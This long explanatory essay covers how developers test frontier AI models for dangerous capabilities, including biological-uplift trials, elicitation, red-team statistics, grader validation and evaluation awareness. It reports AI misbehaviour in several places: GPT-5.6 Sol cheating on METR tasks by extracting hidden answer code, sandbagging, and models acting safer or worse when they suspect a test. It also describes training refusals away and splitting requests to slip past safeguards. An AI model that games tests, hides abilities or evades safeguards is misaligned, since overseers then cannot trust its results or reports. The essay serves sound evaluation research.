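The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues calculated a 5.9% probability of an advantage at least this large if the models made no difference, which just missed their 5% threshold. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the result met the threshold. But this was one of several comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for the number they made.

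They later combined the results from all five exercises in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper limit by coincidence.) The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

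People with models also got further in the exercises they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher in the model group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps follow one another. A group that is ahead at the second step will probably still be ahead at the third, even if the model gives no further help. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, mostly by helping people start and get through the earlier steps.

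### What the trial could have detected

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions were far too high, and so few people succeeded that the trial had much less power than planned.

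With these group sizes and a 6.6% success rate in the control group, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the success rate with models was at least about 22%, or about 20% under a less strict statistical test. A 22% rate would mean about 17 successes in the model group, which had four. The researchers themselves calculated a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. To detect a doubling reliably, they would have needed nearly 300 people in each group.

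The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but poor evidence for or against a twofold one. Because a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers set the largest uplift they would consider acceptable and check whether the data exclude anything greater. They give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a developer. The laboratory results would pass a test with that limit, but probably not one with a limit of two. A limit of five looks too generous for a weapon that could start a pandemic, since doubling the number of people able to make it seems enough to worry about.

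### Trials of written plans

Developers have mostly run cheaper trials in which people write a plan and experts grade it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, describes one that Anthropic ran that year. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the other six companies, but a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues includes earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta.

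According to that survey, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group. After this and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic technical training. The company released the model with stronger safeguards, according to its accompanying report, *System card* (2025).

The ratio between the two groups' scores depends partly on how many easy marks the rubric includes, so a score 2.5 times as high does not make a plan 2.5 times as likely to work. Suppose the control group averages 20 marks out of 100 and the model group 50. If the rubric also had 20 easy marks that everyone earned, the averages would be 40 and 70, and the same plans would give a ratio of 1.75. The ratios also vary between trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for Anthropic's two tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 on drafting acquisition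 plans. Older trials by the research organisation RAND (15 teams) and OpenAI (100 people) gave ratios of 0.94 and 1.15, neither of them statistically significant.

Anthropic repeated another written trial often enough to compare models. Biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for making a virus that is difficult to work with. Graders looked for up to 18 critical failures, each of which would make the whole procedure fail. The figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its later card for Claude Mythos Preview.

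| Model people used | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 |

In the first three rows, people with more days did better, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions may explain some of the differences, although it gives the working time as 16 hours in each of the last three rounds. The last two rows are easier to compare and suggest a real improvement. The 12 people with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than the six with only the internet.

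However, nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best one written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. The groups therefore had the same success rate, but the model considerably reduced the number of mistakes. This could matter to someone who had time to find and correct the remaining errors.

Anthropic originally treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning. In February 2026 it lowered the figure to 1.8, arguing that this better reflected the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 was below the old threshold but well above the new one. The lower figure is reasonable if Anthropic wants to know when a protocol is nearly ready to use, but the change removed an earlier warning just before a model would have triggered it.

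Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with additional tools. They averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as the protocols people wrote with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a model-only condition in every trial, because without one testers can't tell whether people and the model achieve more together or people mostly pass on what the model wrote. If people mostly pass on the model's work, an attacker's lack of expertise may matter less for the written part of the work.

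In June 2026 Anthropic reported trials with Claude Mythos 5. Seven chemists with the model clearly outperformed three who had only the internet. In a biology trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The most worrying result came from a benign exercise on protecting crops, in which every team had the model. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that the graders estimated would have taken about 72 working days without AI.

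Anthropic took this as a sign that the model might replace specialist knowledge on some tasks. That possibility is important, but six teams are too few to establish it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two best teams would both be generalists one time in five, and luck could produce the same order even if the knowledge did matter. The exercise also had no group working without the model, so the graders could only estimate the time saved.

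### Why paper and laboratory results differ

The written trials mostly show clearer benefits than the laboratory trial, but they used different people, and the 2026 ones used newer models. Anthropic's biologists and chemists had PhDs, so they could ask precise questions and catch some of the model's errors. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 gave more help to chemists with more expertise. Hong and colleagues studied novices, who are closer to the amateurs in many threat models.

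Written and laboratory tasks also require different skills. Language models are good at gathering published information and arranging it into a plan, which earns marks on a written task. In the laboratory, people must also keep samples free of contamination, judge by eye whether cells are healthy, and handle small volumes accurately. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

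In the DNA exercise, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but got them right at about the same rate as the control group. A grader might give partial credit to a plan with these errors, even though the experiment would fail.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells might have helped. Training participants to use the models better could therefore increase uplift. Encouraging heavier use might not be enough, because people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

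Grading written plans can also understate how much a model helps. A plan gets one grade, but someone in a laboratory can see that an experiment has failed, ask the model why, and try again. An error that graders count as critical may delay a real attacker by only a few days. But the laboratory trial did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the exercises into one continuous process. Neither kind of trial measures the chance that a real attack succeeds.

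### Trials take months and models change in weeks

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so they did most of their work with older models. By the month of publication, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

Written trials are faster, but still too slow to run in the final days before a release. Anthropic ran its written trials for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on earlier low-refusal versions, and used automated tests to check that these versions were comparable in ability to the finished models. For Mythos 5, it expected the earlier and finished versions to be similar but did not compare them directly, which leaves a gap in the evidence for a model it considered close to a threshold.

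Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores between trials. Researchers would fit an equation to past results, such as U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂, where U is the uplift ratio, each B is a benchmark score and each β is a fitted weight. A developer could then run a new trial only when the predicted uplift crossed a limit. This could save a lot of time, but there are too few comparable trials to fit a reliable equation. Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to uplift, since models in the laboratory trial that beat experts on biology benchmarks gave novices at most modest help.

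The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically and applying the results to representative models, which is more practical for now. One trial with 600 people would be more useful than six with 100 each, and several companies could share the cost. The Forum has already helped fund the laboratory trial, and staff from several developers advised on its design.

The main difficulty is deciding how long a result remains valid. If a trial finds large uplift from one model, more capable successors will probably help at least as much, so the warning still applies. A finding of little uplift can go out of date sooner, because the next model may remove the obstacle that stopped most participants. Developers should therefore repeat a trial sooner when it found little uplift, and ahead of schedule if a new model does much better at the steps where people failed.

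## Drawing out a model's full ability and scoring it

A model's test score can fall far short of what the model is able to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was preparing to publish. The version meant for release scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and gave the model more practice in biology, it scored higher than human experts. The zero showed that the model refused direct requests but didn't measure what it knew.

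Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. It can take an afternoon or cost millions of dollars, and how much a developer should do depends on the attacker they have in mind.

### Elicitation in order of effort

The easiest step is to improve the prompt. Testers state the task clearly, show the model a worked example, ask it to reason before answering, and check the transcripts for trivial failures, such as answers in the wrong format.

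The next method is to give the model *tools*, such as a web browser, a way to run code, and scaffolding. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a browser better because it had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. One public set of hacking tests was first run without elicitation. Google's Project Naptime then used basic techniques to raise the score on one class of those tests from 5% to 100%.

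More attempts help most when the attacker can tell which one worked. An intruder can run an attack 50 times and keep the attempt that gets in, whereas someone with 50 answers to a biology question can't tell which is right. One workaround is to take the most common answer, but Wallace and colleagues found that this did not improve scores on either of the two biology tests where they tried it.

A *low-refusal model* takes more work to make, and if the model's weights are private, usually only the developer can do it. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on a general science exam held up. The exam scores matter because a clumsy method could reduce the model's ability along with its refusals.

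A low-refusal model that still refuses some requests can also get a misleadingly low score. Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in the replica network but refuses a quarter of them at random. It will score 45%, just under the developer's 50% line in the running example. Developers should therefore publish the remaining refusal rate, which they have not always done. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed company reports from 2024 in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They noted that Anthropic did not define "low-refusal" and that models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests.

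The most expensive step is further training on the dangerous subject itself. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on public and internal biology data, had it practice using a browser, and trained it not to refuse. Scores rose on many of the biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it got better at biology. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for that skill.

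One unsuccessful training run is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studied models made to underperform deliberately and found that the results of fine-tuning on very few examples varied widely between runs. A developer with a small training set should repeat the run several times and report both the best and the average result.

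### Matching the effort to the attacker

OpenAI decided how much effort to put into drawing out gpt-oss's abilities by describing an adversary. This adversary is a group that has machine-learning expertise, can collect its own data and can spend a seven-figure sum on computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The description fits a model with public weights, which anyone can retrain, but it would exaggerate the danger from an amateur who can only use a chat window.

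The table applies the same reasoning to the coding model in the running example (the pairings are illustrative).

| Attacker | What the attacker can do | What the developer should test |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with a few hundred dollars and the public product | Copy known tricks, use ready-made tools, retry often | A low-refusal model with ordinary tools and many attempts |
| Criminal group with engineers and the public product | Build its own scaffolding and run thousands of attempts | A low-refusal model with the best scaffolding available and a large budget |
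| Well-funded group that has the weights | Remove refusals and train the model further | A model trained specifically for the harmful task |

Testing with a low-refusal model is reasonable even for threats from amateurs, who never get such a model, because they can get past the safeguards if somebody else has published a method that works. OpenAI used a low-refusal version of o3 as a rough upper limit on what an adversary could get by bypassing the model's refusals or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

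*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats tests under hostile fine-tuning as necessary when a developer intends to publish a model's weights, because ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case.

More elicitation does not always make a test more accurate. Almost any model would improve with enough training on attack data, and the result would then reflect the training as much as the model. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by comparing gpt-oss with models attackers could already get. The retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three, and it was at most marginally ahead of other open models. Those open models had not had the same hostile training, so the comparison with them probably overstated what gpt-oss added, and OpenAI went on to release gpt-oss.

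Critics usually complain that companies do too little to draw out a model's full ability. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers underestimate their models as a result, and share too little detail for outsiders to tell by how much. Readers of a system card should look for the tools, number of attempts, token budget and model version used in testing. If these are missing, a low score may reflect too little effort by the testers rather than the model's limits.

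### Testing with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should test both the low-refusal model and the public version and report both results, because each combination of results calls for a different decision.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often answers them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Release is probably safe, perhaps even of the weights | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
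| **Dangerous ability found** | Restricted access may be safe, if nobody can steal or retrain the weights | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

A developer that tests only a model's abilities doesn't learn whether the model will refuse harmful requests. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the developer cannot say whether restricted access would be safe. Testing only refusals leaves the model's abilities unknown. A model that refuses everything may be incapable of serious harm, or it may give serious help once someone finds a new way around its refusals.

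To illustrate this, Bowen and colleagues tested four models from 2024. They had no low-refusal versions, so they measured ability with about 400 of WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, which are so mild that the public models almost never refuse them. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests that a weapon-maker might send, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

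| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The first two models look the same on ability, and the last three on refusals. Compliance alone shows that GPT-4o's safeguards were weaker than o1's, but the right response also depends on ability. Because both models did well on the chemistry questions, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, while the priority for o1 was to protect its weights. In their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues set the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and say that both are arbitrary. With an accuracy threshold of 80%, all four models would count as lacking the dangerous ability.

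The experiment is better as a demonstration than as a measurement. With 39 requests, a compliance rate of 10% to 15% means about four to six answers, and the 95% confidence interval around each of those rates extends past 20%. GPT-4o clearly complied more often than the other models, but the data don't show that the others were below the threshold. The requests also didn't try to get around the safeguards, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a user who did. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing that separately.

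Bowen and colleagues argue that testing both a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards helps a company plan, even when one test is enough to make a convincing safety case. One can be enough because refusals don't matter if the model can't do the dangerous task, and ability doesn't matter if the safeguards are reliable. But testing safeguards on a weak model lets the company find failures while they can do little harm, and knowing the model's underlying ability tells the company how much to spend on guarding the weights. The case for running both tests is strongest when the model has dangerous abilities, because safeguards that have held so far can fail suddenly. However, a low-refusal model is a valuable target for theft, so a company that makes one purely for testing has to protect it at least as well as the product.

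In 2024, outside evaluators mostly had access only to the public versions of models. By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR both the final version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and one described as "railfree".

### Repeated attempts and clean results

Suppose an attack on a safeguard works 1% of the time. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

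1 − (1 − p)^k

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can make 100 attempts in minutes with a program that sends the requests, so the safeguard may barely slow them down.

The assumption of independence matters because an average success rate of 1% could also come from 100 prompts of which one always works and 99 never do. Repeating one of the 99 would achieve nothing. Testers should estimate the success rate for each task or prompt separately and then average the results.

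Testers don't know p, but they can estimate it from their own attempts. If they made n attempts and c succeeded, the standard estimate of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. For example, the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished its simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. For an attacker with three attempts, the estimate is 1 − C(7, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 35/120, or 71%. Putting 30% into the simpler formula, which gives estimates that are too low on average, yields 66%. Both figures are imprecise because the true success rate per attempt could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of success in three attempts between 19% and 96%.

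When no attempt succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is zero for every k, which is too optimistic. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate, p, that would still produce no successes 5% of the time. For 100 attempts, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a p of about 3%. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a good approximation.) At that rate, 100 further attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A developer that reports no successes in 100 attempts therefore hasn't ruled out an attack that nearly always works for someone willing to try 100 times.

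Evaluators can also easily overcount attempts. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If each template produces 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 prompts carries about as much information as 150 independent ones. An expert who sends 100 messages and adjusts each one to the last reply has run one trial, because a new trial must start with nothing carried over.

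A rate of harmful responses depends on whether it is calculated per prompt or per response. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that four of 328 prompts had led to a harmful response, or about 1.2%. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so the rate per response, which is what users would experience, is unknown.

### Exact checks, experts and AI graders

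All of these formulas require a way to tell success from failure. An *exact check* uses a program to compare a multiple-choice answer with an answer key, or a submitted code with the one hidden on the server. It uses few resources and gives the same result every time, but it only works for tasks with a definite end point. UK AISI notes that open-ended questions give a much more complete picture of a model's abilities than multiple choice, but are difficult to write and to grade automatically.

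Expert graders can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, which no answer key can do. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. It is useful to know how often they disagree, because evaluators cannot reasonably expect a program to agree with experts more often than the experts agree among themselves.

*AI graders* apply a written rubric to thousands of replies at low cost. In a test on ordinary chatbot answers, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. It also tended to pick longer answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first. Judging which answer is better is much easier than judging whether a synthesis procedure would work, so the same level of agreement can't be assumed for dangerous capabilities. Bowen and colleagues, for instance,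 used the StrongREJECT grader because it agreed closely with people on whether a model had refused, but that doesn't show it can judge whether the chemistry is right.

A more basic problem is that a grader may have the same weaknesses as the model it grades. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its automated system and adds that human review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If both models are wrong about a reagent in the same way, the grader will give full marks to a procedure that would fail. In its guidance on designing evaluations, Anthropic suggests scoring with a different model and recommends that developers publish how closely their graders agree with human experts.

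To validate a grader, a developer can have at least two experts independently label a few hundred replies, including many borderline ones, without seeing the grader's labels. The developer then measures how often the grader agrees with the experts, separately for harmful and harmless replies, because a high overall agreement rate can hide missed harmful replies. If 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a grader that labels every reply harmless agrees with the experts 98% of the time but misses all 20 harmful ones.

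Suppose a better grader catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among the same 1,000 replies it will flag 18 harmful and about 20 harmless ones, and report a rate of 3.8% when the truth is 2%. The developer can correct for this once it knows both error rates:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (3.8% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) ≈ 2%

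The correction depends on the grader's error rates, which may change when a new model writes in a different style, so the developer has to repeat the validation with the new model's replies. If the developer rewrites the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes, the next check also needs fresh replies, because the new instructions were written to fix mistakes on the old ones.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

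A grader can record accurately what a model did and still leave it unclear how capable the model is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

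| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The model, tasks and transcripts are the same in all three rows. METR does not consider any of the figures robust. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so how a few long tasks are scored can change the result a great deal. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

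A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown whether it can do the work. Counting the attempt as a success therefore overstates the model's research skill, while counting it as a failure could understate that skill. Cheating hides an ability much as a refusal does, because in both cases the model never makes an honest attempt. For a hacking test, the higher score, which counts cheating as success, might be the relevant one, since real intruders don't follow the rules of an exercise.

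METR suspects that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. A natural remedy is to rule out the shortcuts more clearly, repair the environment and rerun the long tasks, but METR did not report doing so. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond competing models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it is not based on the time horizon. If a company had published only the first row, its result would have looked much firmer than METR's.

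### Whether red teaming can prove that an ability is absent

A single reproducible success proves that a model can do a task. Failures are harder to interpret, because however long the testers try, someone else may have a better method, and a model that hides an ability produces the same results as one that lacks it. On this argument, red teaming can never show that a model is safe.

On the statistical side, Kaur asks how much a clean result should change testers' view of a model's safety. Suppose one model gives harmful help on one request in 1,000 and another on one in 2,000. The first has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful reply, and the second 77%. A clean result is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, so it hardly helps testers tell which one they have. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the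 safer model.

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. These sets can therefore provide useful information about common failures but almost none about very rare ones. The calculations use assumed rates, and Kaur doesn't claim to know which row describes help with biological weapons. But for a catastrophic harm, even the last row could matter if millions of people use the model.

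Skilled testers can provide much more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a team that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. If that team tries once to break a model and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed set would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence in the 1-in-1,000 case. A team that breaks nearly every model has a high attack success rate, but its results do little to distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

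A developer needs a positive control, a model it knows has the ability, to judge how well a team can draw that ability out. If the testers succeed with that model in nine trials out of ten, their failure with the new model is some evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur says that companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results. A control can still mislead, because the new model may hide an ability that the reference model shows openly (a later section discusses such deliberate underperformance).

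More attempts don't reveal harms that a test set doesn't cover. In one current open-weight model, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) found harms that appeared with non-English prompts and that English benchmarks missed.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no test of behaviour can establish that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model hiding them would behave the same during the test as a model without them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) similarly finds that tests of behaviour set a lower limit on a model's abilities, but an upper limit only if the model cooperates.

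Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One method is the probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Seth and Sankarapu admit that these methods are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. They say the strongest objection to their proposal is that internal evidence might be just as fragile. Outside evaluators also rarely have the access these methods require.

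Their argument is sound for hidden objectives but weaker for abilities. They include "bounded catastrophic capability" among the claims that behavioural tests can't support, yet accept that such tests are often adequate to show narrow limits on capability. The second position is more useful here because a threat model is made of narrow steps. The developer in the running example only has to show that an amateur with the model would probably still get stuck between the first machine and the file server.

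Such a claim might read: "In 300 independent attempts, each with standard tools and up to 20 million tokens, the low-refusal version never reached the file server. At 95% confidence, its success rate under these conditions is below 1%." It specifies the version, the task, the budget and the remaining uncertainty, so another team could check it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind such claims. The most important here are that attackers will not find much better methods, that real networks are at least as hard to attack as the replica, and that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

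The last assumption is easier to defend for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. If skilled testers with a low-refusal version and a generous budget can't get the model to show an ability, an amateur with the public product probably can't either, even if the model has it. But a model that conceals an ability from its testers could still use it for its own purposes, and the bounded claim doesn't rule that out.

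Even for misuse, the upper bound on the success rate may be too high. At a success rate of 1%, 1,000 intruders making one attempt each would succeed about ten times. If each of them tried 30 firms, about 260 of them would succeed at least once. The developer could run thousands more attempts to try to rule this out, or it could assume the model has the ability and rely on safeguards. If its red team had reported only that it found nothing, the developer could not have known why 300 failed attempts were not enough.

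## When a model recognises that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes test results a less reliable guide to what the model would do for a customer or an attacker. If a model uses passwords it comes across in real jobs but leaves them alone whenever a job looks like an exercise, testers will record good behaviour that customers won't get. The term "awareness" does not imply that the model is conscious. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as a collection of partly related behaviours and internal states, since a model can show some of them without the others.

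### How a model can tell

A model might recognise that the replica network in the running example is a test because its 40 machines contain no misspelled file names, half-finished drafts or emails about lunch, or because the one forgotten password is exactly where an intruder needs it. In a test of propensity, the stakes can be implausible. If a model working as an office assistant finds proof of a murder plot in the second email it opens, that is good evidence that the scenario is staged.

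Familiar wording is another clue, because many published tests appear in models' training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes a case in which the model identified the benchmark it was running on.

OpenAI published its own list of clues in December 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company's stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Even when a simulation is built from real, anonymised conversations, a model can recognise the test if a simulated tool reports that a file is missing and then lists it a minute later.

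The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the environment, such as those inconsistent tools, from clues in the task. A developer can fix the clues in the environment, but the task is harder to disguise because many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the simulation was.

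### Looking safer, weaker or worse

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways in which recognising a test can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The model may behave better than it would in real use, or it may sandbag, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test of ability.

A little arithmetic shows how much better behaviour can distort a result. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, r its rate of bad behaviour when it treats a job as real, and s its rate when it suspects a test. Then

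observed rate = a × s + (1 − a) × r

Suppose the model takes the stray password in 20% of jobs it treats as real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see the behaviour in 2% of runs. In 20 runs, they have about a 67% chance of not seeing it at all. In 300 runs, they should see it about six times. More testing can therefore reveal that the behaviour exists, but the measured rate will still be a tenth of the real one.

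In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception partly because it was aware of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

Sandbagging can hide an ability much as refusals do, and keep a model's score below a capability threshold. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* considers two broad motives for it. A model may be reluctant to behave dishonestly, which could lower its score on a test that requires deception. Or it may have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chance of deployment or reducing monitoring. A person could also instruct a model to underperform.

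Awareness can also make a model look worse. On 3 November, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Infobae reports that the results depended on what a model thought the test was measuring. Attempts in which the model correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was 22.8% when the model thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because a model on guard against planted instructions will distrust a genuine warning. The comparison covered only six models, and the tests matched the real sessions only approximately. Still, a developer can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave worse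 in real use than in tests.

Evidence from an outside tester points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to take a shortcut, with and without an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the shortcut rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on one very obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative. More worryingly, Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts on most of peralice's purpose-built traps but cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

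Other studies find small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness had limited influence on behaviour. The paper also distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. A high rate of awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't show how wrong the result is or in which direction.

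### How testers measure awareness

The easiest method is to read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test, which gives a lower bound on how often the model recognises one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models without a reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested. The count can also change for unrelated reasons. In Anthropic's automated audit, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned tests about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the increase more to additional refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

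Following one model through training removes some of these differences. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run, so a test that is convincing at an early checkpoint may not be at a later one. These figures do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed. In a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

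Testers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The usual score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best scores among nine leading models were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would have considered the possibility unprompted.

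Either figure needs a comparison with real use, since a model that suspects a test everywhere has not recognised anything. In the Codex study, the six models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The gap is large, but the second range is also interesting, because it means that models sometimes treat real work as a test. (Claude Mythos 5 did so in the incidents of 2026, when it persuaded itself that the public internet was a simulation.)

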